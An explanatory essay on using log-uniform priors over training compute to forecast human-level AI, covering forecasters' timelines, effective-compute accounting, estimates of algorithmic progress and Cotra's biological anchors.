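# Log-uniform priors on the compute needed for human-level AI, and the evidence from frontier models

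## What the prior claims and why current models bear on it

Forecasters often try to date the arrival of human-level AI by asking how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system, and when some developer will be able to pay for them. Nobody knows the number of operations even roughly, so a forecaster can start with a log-uniform prior, a starting guess that spreads the probability evenly over many powers of ten. AI companies have already built very large models, and outsiders have a fair idea of how much computation went into them and what they can do. Forecasters disagree about how far those models should narrow the guess.

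Forecasters who know the same compute trends disagree by more than a decade about when human-level AI will arrive. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ege Erdil when he expected an AI that could stand in for a remote worker. Erdil said around 2045, meaning an AI able to do "literally everything" that a person can do remotely. Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work, gave a date about five years earlier. Both had come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI computation, so they almost certainly knew how fast that computation was growing. Situational Awareness' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 essay, started from much the same trends but called artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

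Some of the gap comes from differing definitions. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast (the number of years until they put the odds at even). But definitions can't explain all of it. In November 2023, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Erdil all estimated when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people now do fully remotely. Their medians were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil (Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI Timelines*).

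Erdil's timeline has since shortened, though it is hard to say by how much. About a year and a half later, in a conversation with fellow Epoch AI researcher Barnett, who was at the opposite end of the group's internal range, Erdil predicted that full automation of remote work was about 30 years away. This means AI able to do every job that a person could in principle do remotely. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) puts the same milestone about 20 years away, around 2045, with a 30% chance within ten years. Kokotajlo, who is in the other camp, has also shortened his timeline. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An automated coder is an easier milestone than full automation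 of remote work.

### Why forecasters count computation

Training a modern AI model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, which gradually adjust the numbers inside the model until it performs well. Each operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total over a training run is the model's training compute. People write these totals as powers of ten, so 1e26 means 10 to the power 26. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude (OOM), so half an OOM is a factor of about three, and two OOMs are a factor of a hundred.

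Situational Awareness uses Epoch AI's estimates to show how quickly OpenAI's language models moved up this scale. GPT-2 took about 4e21 FLOP in 2019, GPT-3 about 3e23 in 2020 and GPT-4 between 8e24 and 4e25 in 2023, a rise of between three and four OOMs in four years. The essay compares GPT-2's abilities to a preschooler's, GPT-3's to an elementary schooler's and GPT-4's to a smart high schooler's. It acknowledges that the analogy is loose, but infers from it that another increase in compute of similar size should bring a similar jump in ability.

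Counting compute is also practical because one can estimate future budgets and chip supplies but not future insights. Forecasts of this type therefore split the problem into how much compute the milestone needs and when somebody will have it, and treat better algorithms as reductions in the amount needed. In the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo said he had looked at about half a dozen alternatives, including polls of AI scientists and extrapolations of world output, and found them worse. Cotra defended the focus on compute by saying that one might beforehand have put even odds on AI getting steadily more interesting with more compute, or staying dull however much compute it gets because some deep insight is missing. The past decade looks much more like steady improvement.

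Erdil accepts only part of this. Cotra and colleagues report that he gave a 50% chance that, looking back in thirty years, a compute-based model would have captured all or most of what mattered. He said that if he were sure of this, he would roughly agree with Cotra's dates. His long timeline comes largely from the other 50%, in which scaling does not lead to human-level AI and he sees no other clear path. Proving that the compute range is narrow would therefore answer only part of his argument.

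A compute-based forecaster has to guess the compute requirement, which is the least training compute that would yield AI able to do the work in question, at a stated level of algorithms. Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* set that level at 2020 by asking what people could build with that year's ideas and a trillion times more compute. The requirement would presumably be lower with later ideas. Guesses differ a good deal even among people who share the framework, and Kokotajlo said that his own distribution sat a few orders of magnitude below Cotra's.

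### Spreading the guess over powers of ten

A prior is the probability distribution that someone holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. A log-uniform prior gives each factor of ten between two endpoints the same probability. Take invented endpoints of 1e26 and 1e30 FLOP. Four factors of ten lie between them, so each gets 25%:

- 1e26 to 1e27: 25%
- 1e27 to 1e28: 25%
- 1e28 to 1e29: 25%
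- 1e29 to 1e30: 25%

If the endpoints are *a* and *b*, the probability that the requirement is at most *c* is (log *c* − log *a*) / (log *b* − log *a*). The median is the geometric mean of the endpoints, which here is 1e28.

A uniform prior over the number of FLOP is less modest than it looks. Nine-tenths of the numbers between zero and 1e30 lie above 1e29, so a forecaster who treated every number in that range as equally likely would be about 90% sure that the requirement lay in the top factor of ten. Someone who doesn't know the answer shouldn't be that sure. A log-uniform prior suits a forecaster who doesn't know even the scale of the answer, because it gives each order of magnitude the same probability. The probabilities also stay the same if compute is counted in trillions of FLOP.

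The forecaster has to choose the prior's endpoints, and the resulting probabilities depend heavily on that choice. If the lower end of the example stays at 1e26 and the upper end moves from 1e30 to 1e36, the range covers ten factors of ten, each gets 10%, and the chance that 1e28 FLOP would be enough drops from 50% to 20%, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. The forecaster can't leave out the upper end, because an equal share for each of infinitely many factors of ten would be zero. Sharp cutoffs are also artificial, since one at 1e30 treats 9e29 FLOP as possible and 2e30 as impossible. A careful forecaster would let the probability tail off instead.

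A more basic objection to the log-uniform prior is that its upper end usually comes from one particular way of building AI, typically a very wasteful one, such as replaying evolution on a computer. Knowing that this method would work with some huge amount of compute is little help in estimating how much a quite different method would need. Defenders can reply that spreading probability evenly across orders of magnitude represents having no further information, and that anyone with better information should add it. That is fair, but it means the prior is a starting point that should give way quickly to solid evidence.

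Few forecasters use the label "log-uniform". Erdil told Barnett that, because he lacks a clear trend to extrapolate, he uses an "evolutionary prior", which asks how hard the task might be given how much useful computation could have happened in evolutionary history. Estimates drawn from biology in this way are called biological anchors. On top of that, he puts "some fairly uncertain prior conditional on us not yet being there". A log-uniform prior simplifies this reasoning into a form readers can check, because it depends only on two endpoints and some arithmetic.

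A log-uniform prior, though a simplification, can be compared with Erdil's estimates. In a discussion with Barnett, Erdil said he expected training runs of around 1e30 FLOP by the end of the decade. He put the chance of something on a par with the human brain by then at 20% or 25% if the compute-based view is basically right, and at about 15% after allowing for the chance that it is wrong. If the range of possible compute requirements starts at 1e26 FLOP, matching the 20% to 25% estimate means assigning about 5% to 6% to each of the four orders of magnitude up to 1e30. A log-uniform prior would then have to span 16 to 20 orders of magnitude, ending somewhere between 1e42 and 1e46 FLOP. This range is calculated from Erdil's figures and is not one he gave.

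The prior is only one source of his dates. His 2025 essay argues mainly from money. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing without a slowdown, it would take seven or eight years to reach the level he associates with automated remote work, and he expects a slowdown.

### Three things a frontier model can tell a forecaster

The likelihood is the probability of seeing the evidence if a given compute requirement were the true one. When evidence arrives, the forecaster multiplies the prior probability of each possible requirement by the corresponding likelihood, then rescales the results so that they total 100%. This gives the posterior, the distribution the forecaster should hold after seeing the evidence. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, provides three kinds of evidence, and much of the disagreement comes from people having different kinds in mind.

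If a developer trains a model with 1e27 FLOP and it can't automate remote work, one explanation is that the compute was not enough. In the example above, the lowest factor of ten then drops out and the other three rise to 33% each. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* makes a similar adjustment because training runs of about 1e25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI. But the developer may have had enough compute and used poor data or the wrong training method. If a model with enough compute had a one-in-five chance of failing for such reasons, the lowest factor of ten keeps about 6%. Critics of the wide prior accept this adjustment but say it affects only the bottom of the range. Defenders say the removed probability must move to higher amounts of compute, and that an even spread puts most of it far up the range. Erdil argues that until about 2022, one could say models fell short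 of people because they had less training compute than a human brain, which he puts at about 1e24 FLOP. Models have since passed that figure and still fall short, so he concludes that today's methods must be much less efficient than the brain, though he does not know how fast that gap is closing.

Critics of the prior rest most of their case on what current models can do. They say a model that writes software, reasons through graduate-level science and works unattended for hours is much more probable if the compute requirement is one or two orders of magnitude away than if it is fifteen away. A common measure of this ability is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, compiles the best-known series of these measurements. Patel told Erdil and Besiroglu that the horizon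 was doubling about every seven months, which would bring tasks of a month or more by 2030. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, reports that by the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed some tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 16 hours. That was at the upper edge of what METR's tests could measure, and the measurement was noisy. Defenders answer that computers were always going to do well early on these kinds of task. Erdil told Patel that chess and Go were complex reasoning too, and that the programs that mastered them did not turn into general workers.

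Defenders of the prior give more weight to the skills current models lack than to their scores, because each broad missing skill, such as carrying out a long plan in an unfamiliar setting, may require further OOMs of compute, as earlier skills did. Critics think that most of these gaps can be closed with little extra compute. Patel pointed out that turning a raw language model into a competent chatbot took about 1% more compute, and asked why agency should be different. Besiroglu replied that such steps look small only in hindsight, once the hardware, data and techniques that made them possible are in place.

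The invented range of four OOMs is enough to show how the three combine. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the model's abilities are four times as probable if the requirement is between 1e27 and 1e28 as if it is higher, and that its failures are twice as probable in the higher case as in the lower one.

| Compute requirement (FLOP) | Prior | After "not enough" | After abilities | After missing skills |
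|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e26 to 1e27 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1e27 to 1e28 | 25% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| 1e28 to 1e29 | 25% | 33% | 17% | 25% |
| 1e29 to 1e30 | 25% | 33% | 17% | 25% |

For a reader who thinks the abilities are no more probable under a low requirement than under a high one, the four becomes a one, and the bottom row ends at 40% instead of 25%. Two people can therefore share the prior and agree on every test score, yet reach different conclusions because they disagree about the likelihoods. The table also multiplies the two ratios as if they were independent. A model's strengths and gaps partly reflect the same fact, that it is good at short, checkable tasks and bad at long, messy ones, so counting both at full strength overstates how much anyone has learned.

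All such reasoning can be checked without numbers, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should already have made it. Barnett asked Erdil why, if every update in recent years had shortened his forecast, he did not "update all the way" and join the people with shorter ones. Erdil said that he had not updated often enough to conclude that there was a bias. The record since then does not settle the question. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) plots the published medians of well-known forecasters. Several medians moved to later dates between 2025 and 2026, after two years in which most had moved earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 then moved to an earlier date again.

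## Deciding which compute to count, and placing current models on the scale

Before updating a prior on a frontier model, a forecaster has to put the model on the same scale as the prior. The obvious scale is physical compute, the number of FLOP the chips performed during training. But the same number of FLOP produces a better model each year, because researchers keep finding better algorithms and data. A compute requirement estimated in 2020 therefore can't be compared directly with the training compute of a 2025 model, much as wages from different decades can't be compared without adjusting for inflation.

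Effective compute adjusts for algorithmic progress by multiplying physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If algorithms have become 100 times as efficient since 2020, a training run of 1e26 FLOP today counts as 1e28 FLOP, and should produce roughly what 1e28 FLOP would have produced with 2020 algorithms. Nobody had 1e28 FLOP in 2020, so the comparison is with a training run that never happened, which is one reason estimates of the gain differ so much.

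Forecasters can use any reference year for algorithms, provided they use it for both the requirement and the AI models' compute. Kokotajlo's trillionfold thought experiment and Cotra's 2020 forecast used 2020, and Epoch AI's interactive model used 2023. Comparing 5e26 physical FLOP with a requirement stated in 2020 FLOP makes the goal seem further away than it is. If a forecaster lowers the requirement to allow for better algorithms and then multiplies an AI model's compute by the same gain, the progress is counted twice.

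### What belongs in the total

The final training run uses only part of a developer's research compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments, and other AI companies show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at about $5 billion and the cost of GPT-4.5's final run at between $200 million and just under $500 million. These figures suggest that counting all research compute would raise the total by a factor of 10 to 25, or slightly more than one OOM. This is somewhat too high, because the $5 billion paid for work on several models.

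Whether to count the compute used for experiments depends on the question. The compute requirement is a minimum, so it excludes failed attempts, which a developer who already had the recipe wouldn't need to repeat. A forecaster who wants to know when somebody will find the recipe has to include them, because enough compute for one final run may not be enough for the search. Forecasters can easily mix up the two totals by comparing an anchor taken from evolution, which includes every failed attempt, with the published figure for a model, which includes none.

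Reinforcement learning raises a similar question. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text (pre-training), then adjust it with further training (post-training). Reinforcement learning is a kind of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so leaving out post-training changed the total by about 1%. It stopped being safe to leave out around September 2024, when developers learned to train reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months.

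Even if reinforcement learning used as much compute as pre-training, counting it would only double a model's physical compute, adding about a third of an OOM. It raises effective compute much more. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training lets a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though this estimate rests on limited data and varies by benchmark.

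Developers also use large models to produce training data for smaller ones. In distillation, the small model learns to copy the large one's outputs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. The apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency comes from leaving out the compute used to train BERT. A forecaster estimating the compute needed to reach an ability for the first time has to include the larger model's training compute.

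Inference compute, the compute spent when a model runs, is the hardest to account for because it can substitute for training compute. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The newer one came seven and a half months later and beat the older one on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute, but it wrote so much more text per answer that it cost more to run. Counting only training compute would show an efficiency gain of about tenfold and miss the higher running cost.

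Erdil thinks inference compute will be a serious constraint on automating remote work. He expects AI systems to need, at first, at least as much compute as the brains of the workers they replace, and he estimates a brain's compute at 1e15 FLOP per second. By his figures, NVIDIA's data-center chips could together perform about 4e21 FLOP per second at the end of 2024, equivalent to 4 million brains. An estimate of the training compute required for human-level AI should therefore state the budget for running the model. Doing a job on a budget of a thousand times the worker's wage is a different milestone from doing it at that wage, and presumably requires less training.

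### How well outsiders know the numbers

Developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model, so when critics of the wide prior speak of models with known compute, they are usually relying on outside estimates based on what companies disclose about chips, training time, model size and data. GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP, the logarithmic midpoint of the range that Situational Awareness gives. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 1e26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data. Its successor, Grok 4, took about 5e26 FLOP, or 25 times as much as GPT-4. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question that opened in September 2025, names Grok 4 as the largest model in Epoch AI's estimates.

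A year later, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Epoch also reports there that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest run by September 2026 would be around 3e27 FLOP. Either growth has slowed or outsiders no longer know about the biggest runs, and probably both are true.

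Compute estimates for the closed models of 2026 are mostly informal guesses. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, suggests 1.3e27 FLOP for a model that is "probably Mythos 5", from Anthropic, and possibly also OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Another, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, guesses that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, were the right size for 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute, or 2e26 to 5e26 FLOP. The second post bases its guess on the size of the chip clusters available in 2024. Neither post's figures come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

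When developers disclosed too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI estimated the training compute of some language models from their benchmark scores. These estimates are reasonable for counting how many models exceed a compute threshold, but they cannot help a forecaster learn what a given amount of compute can do, because they already assume the usual relation between compute and benchmark scores. Forecasters should leave them out of any update on models' abilities.

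The most capable models are also often not the largest. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Each earlier whole-number version of GPT used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern. Epoch AI says OpenAI applied heavy post-training to a smaller model because it faced pressure from rivals and lacked the time and data to do the same at GPT-4.5's size. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute.

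A forecaster should therefore keep two compute figures separate. The largest run's failure to automate remote work is evidence against requirements up to about 5e26. The abilities of the best models of 2025 should be matched to those models' own compute, which for most of them was under about 6e25, nearly an order of magnitude lower.

Even so, physical compute is the easy part of placing current models on the scale. Estimates and guesses for the largest models since Grok 4 range from 2e26 to 1.3e27, a spread of less than one OOM, which hardly matters on a prior that spans ten or twenty OOMs.

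### How fast algorithms have improved

The gain in algorithmic efficiency is much less certain. The usual historical figure of about 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues that covers the years 2012 to 2023. They began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

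L is the error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters), and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. They assumed that better algorithms make a model behave as if N and D had each grown by a fixed percentage every year since the reference year. They estimated these percentages by fitting the equation to hundreds of past models, then used them to calculate how fast the compute needed for a given performance has fallen. The method covers only pre-training. Epoch AI reports that on updated data the 95% confidence interval for this fall runs from 1.5x to 64x a year.

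The true historical rate might even lie below that interval. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Whitfill points out that developers choose how much data to use, and that this choice may be correlated with the quality of their algorithms. Past models would then be a misleading guide to the effect of data alone. Whitfill compared the historical pattern with experiments that held the algorithm fixed, and found that the historical pattern seemed to understate the effect of data. If so, the 2024 method attributes to algorithms some gains that came from data. A first-pass correction divides the exponential growth rate by nine, which would turn 3x a year into about 1.13x.

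Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different route. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, for each of 179 models, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They found k from families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe, so only compute varied. They then tracked how fast b rose among frontier models. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

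The weak point is k, which they could estimate only from twelve of Meta's Llama models, in three families. Llama 2 alone gives 4x a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x. Across the three families, the uncertainty ranges from 1x (no progress) to 50x.

Scher instead measured what he calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a level of ability falls once a model has reached it. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, he took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell by a median of 16x a year across levels and by a weighted average of about 60x, with single levels ranging from 2x to 30,000x. His overall guess for the coming year was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

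A critic in the comments objected that the result was driven by two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher reran the analysis without them and got an average of 44x and the same median of 16x. The critic withdrew the objection but still thought such scattered results made the method unreliable. Their forecasts were nonetheless close. Scher expected somebody to roughly match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score with a twentieth of its compute by the end of September 2026, and the critic expected it to take about a thirteenth.

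However, the conversion requires an estimate of how far a frontier developer's FLOP would have gone in 2020, and catch-up doesn't quite measure that. Followers can copy a leader's methods, distill its models and train for benchmarks that didn't exist when the leader started. Scher himself distinguishes catch-up from progress at the frontier, and adds that better algorithms could in principle matter most there, if extra compute at the frontier brings sharply diminishing returns. The simpler reading, that catch-up overstates progress at the frontier, seems more likely to me.

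After reviewing these and other estimates, Epoch AI's newsletter puts the efficiency gain at about 10x a year for all training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. But it expresses unease about the figure, because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10x a year, their efficiency would differ by a factor of about a million, yet their designs are not that different. The newsletter suggests that much of the gain came from better training data.

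### Converting Grok 4 into 2020 FLOP

Grok 4's 5e26 physical FLOP, in 2025, can serve as a worked example. Moving it to 2020 algorithms means multiplying by five years of gains. The products below are simple arithmetic on the published rates:

| Gain per year | What the rate describes | Gain over five years | Grok 4 in 2020-algorithm FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 243 | 1e29 |
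| 6x | Frontier models, combined benchmarks | 7,776 | 4e30 |
| 10x | Newsletter's best guess, all training | 100,000 | 5e31 |
| 16x | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025, median | about 1 million | 5e32 |

Grok 4's estimated position on the scale differs by 3.6 OOMs between the first row and the last, only because the assumed rate of algorithmic progress differs. Its distance from the goal changes by the same amount. With a hypothetical requirement of 1e34 FLOP at 2020 algorithms, Grok 4 falls short by 4.9 OOMs if progress is 3x a year, but by only 1.3 OOMs if it is 16x.

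At 60x a year, Grok 4 would be at 4e35, slightly more than a trillion times the compute of GPT-3. If that rate held for the whole period, the increase in compute that Kokotajlo's thought experiment imagines would already have happened, and it would have produced Grok 4. This is a good reason not to extend a catch-up rate from 2023 to 2025 back to 2020.

Choosing 2025 as the reference year puts Grok 4 at 5e26 FLOP by definition, but a requirement estimated in 2020 FLOP must then be divided by the same uncertain factor. Forecasters avoid this uncertainty only if they can build the whole prior in present-day FLOP.

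### Innovations that work only at large scale

Erdil, who helped produce some of these estimates, doubts that a single multiplier exists. He argues that most important innovations seem to work only at large scale. Gains from better algorithms would then depend on how much compute a developer has, and might end if compute stopped growing.

Seven months later, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) published experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that partly support his view. They took a small modern language model, swapped its components for older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the changes together made less than a 10x difference, whereas the 2024 paper's rate implies 22,000x between 2012 and 2023.

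Gundlach and colleagues then compared two whole designs at different scales. The older one, the LSTM, reads text in sequence and carries a running memory. The newer one, the transformer, dates from 2017 and underlies the GPT models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, the researchers estimated that switching to early transformers gave a 352x efficiency gain. Chinchilla scaling, a later correction to the balance between model size and training data, added a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two innovations account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct.

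The extrapolation is long. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 1e17 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 1e23. It also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. The experiments are still strong evidence against treating the multiplier as a constant. Gundlach and colleagues show that one series of improved transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but nothing when compared with an ordinary transformer.

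The 2020 conversion leaves out the largest gain on the list, the transformer, because GPT-3 already used it. The remaining gains are 3.7x for Chinchilla scaling and at most 2.6x for the innovations that don't depend on scale. Multiplying these by up to 3x for better datasets and 1.7x for better ways of splitting text into pieces, both rough figures from the same paper, and by 10x for reasoning training gives about 500x. That would put Grok 4 at roughly 2e29 FLOP on the 2020 scale, close to the 3x row of the table.

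No source contains this tally, and it could be too high or too low. Combined gains are usually smaller than the product of the individual gains. In one of the paper's tests, improvements with a product of 21.7x gave a combined gain of only 7.9x. But Chinchilla scaling gives a larger gain at Grok 4's size than at the smaller budgets that the 3.7x is based on, and the tally omits any improvements that developers have kept secret. Still, justifying the 16x row would require finding another factor of 2,000.

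Later papers accept the finding but disagree about its implications. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) agrees that capability is not simply algorithmic quality multiplied by training compute. But it suggests that researchers may have produced algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If so, a halt in compute growth might lead them to look for gains at a fixed scale, and there would be less reason to share Erdil's worry that progress would dry up.

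*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats the finding as a change in the exponent of the scaling law, which makes the multiplier grow with compute. This would change the width of a forecaster's range as well as its position. Suppose a model's avoidable error falls in proportion to C^−p under old algorithms and C^−q under new ones, where C is training compute and q is larger than p. Matching a new run of size C then takes an old run proportional to C^(q/p), so each OOM today is worth q/p OOMs on the old scale. If q were twice p, a prior ten OOMs wide at 2020 algorithms would be five OOMs wide in today's FLOP. A constant multiplier would shift the range but leave it ten OOMs wide.

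The stretching since 2020 may be modest. Gundlach and colleagues found almost the same exponent for transformers with and without the main design changes made after 2017. They did not test better data or reinforcement learning in this way, and either could have changed the exponent.

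## Choosing the lower and upper ends of the range

After deciding which FLOP to count, a forecaster still has to choose the lower and upper ends of the range of possible compute requirements. The best-known attempt is Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which uses six comparisons with brains, genomes and evolution. She defines transformative AI (TAI) as a model that could by itself make the economy grow about ten times as fast, either by doing a wide range of jobs or by speeding up research enormously. This is a slightly different milestone from full automation of remote work. She gives all her requirements as the FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms.

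### How the six anchors work

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Cotra assumed that a human brain performs about 1e15 FLOP per second, drawing on Carlsmith (2020), an Open Philanthropy study of the brain's computing power. A person takes about 1e9 seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity, and multiplying the two numbers gives 1e24 FLOP. The 1e15 estimate is uncertain by a couple of OOMs either way.

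She did not expect the methods of 2020 to learn as efficiently as a child, so she centered this anchor three OOMs higher, at 1e27. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost every job that involves language. Babies may also be born with some grasp of faces, objects and grammar, which a model would have to learn from scratch. She chose three OOMs "somewhat arbitrarily" and allowed for a long tail of higher values.

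Three more anchors start from the size of a neural network. Cotra assumed that a transformative model working at human speed would need about 1e16 FLOP per second, ten times as much as a brain. She then estimated how many parameters it would have. The networks of 2020 performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter per input, and a model that talks, reads and reacts like a person might process from one input every ten seconds to ten inputs a second. She chose a ratio of about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

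The training requirement then follows from a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute for one second of the model's experience at human speed, and P is the number of parameters. The model needs K × P^α training examples, and she estimated from existing models and theory that K is about 1,700 and α about 0.8. H is the number of seconds of experience in each example. With 3e14 parameters the model needs about 6.5e14 examples, and if each one lasts 32 seconds, the total is about 2e32 FLOP. Multiplying central values this way is a check on the method. She combined whole probability distributions instead, and her median for this case was lower, about 1e31 FLOP.

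Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty was H, the effective horizon length. H measures how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it is doing better than a slightly different version of itself. A text prediction can be checked immediately against the next word, but the results of a research project might take years. H is a property of training, unlike METR's time horizon, which describes finished models.

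A short horizon might be enough because many jobs break up into brief, repetitive tasks. A customer service model, for instance, could learn mainly by predicting what a human agent would say next. The argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly the models of 2020 learned. OpenAI Five trained on 7,000 years of play in the video game Dota, while professional players of such games need a few years. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as quickly as a person does, and that training would have to produce this ability to learn (meta-learning). Natural selection produced it in animals over generations that lasted months or years, so it might also take months or years to tell which of two models learns better.

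She also listed ways around the problem. People could reward a model for steps they expect to help later, as parents praise a child for doing homework. Developers could train short pieces of reasoning and chain them together. Skills learned on short tasks might also carry over to long ones.

One of her illustrations shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a fraction q of the training examples lasts one second, the same fraction of the remainder lasts ten seconds, and so on up to 1e9 seconds. If q is 0.8, the average example lasts 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it lasts 4.4 years. Training compute is proportional to H, so that change in a number nobody had measured raises the requirement by about five OOMs. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible, and divided the possibilities into three bands, each three OOMs wide. (Her text prints 8.8 hours as the bottom of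 the longest band, but 1e6 seconds, or 12 days, fits the width and the one-year median that she gives.)

The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters. The human genome holds about 7.5e8 bytes, and evolution found the brain by searching among compact genomes, not among all possible brains. If AI researchers could do something similar, they might need only 7.5e8 parameters, though each example would last between 1 and 32 years. The median is 3e33 FLOP. Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design such a compact architecture. She also had some evidence against the anchor. A mouse's genome is about as long as a person's, so by this reasoning, training a mouse-sized model that learns new video games as quickly as people do should have cost only about $2 million in 2020, but nobody had managed to do it.

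The evolution anchor is an estimate of the total computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons, which appeared around 600 million years, or about 1e16 seconds, ago. Cotra assumed that 1e21 animals were alive at any moment and that each had the nervous system of a nematode, a tiny worm, at 1e4 FLOP per second. Together they perform 1e25 FLOP per second, or 1e41 FLOP over the whole period. Treating every animal as a worm is more reasonable than it sounds, because today's seven billion humans together perform about 7e24 FLOP per second, slightly less than the worms, and humans did not exist for nearly all of that period.

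### How the mixture becomes so wide

Cotra then gave each anchor a weight, her probability that the true requirement would be roughly where that anchor puts it.

| Anchor | Main input | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | 7.5e8 parameters | 3e33 | 10% |
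| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per example | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | Requirement above all the anchors | No estimate | 10% |

The lifetime median is 1e28 instead of 1e27 because she had already updated on the absence of a transformative model. DeepMind used 1e23 FLOP for its StarCraft program AlphaStar, and if that were enough, some company would probably have built a transformative model. She therefore ruled out everything below 1e23 and discounted values from there up to 1e27, with smaller discounts for higher values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, but very little of the others'.

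She acknowledged that the weights are judgments. She put the chance that the evolution anchor's amount of compute or less would be enough at 90%, mainly because machines had already learned to recognize objects and control movement with a tiny fraction of the compute that evolution needed to produce those abilities. She thought 75% was also defensible, but could not see how anyone would defend less than 50%.

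The medians alone cover 13 OOMs, from 1e28 to 1e41, and each anchor has a spread of several OOMs around its median. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett says the full range spans more than 20 OOMs, with non-negligible probability anywhere from 1e24 to 1e50. Much of the width comes from the horizon, which alone can vary by nine OOMs.

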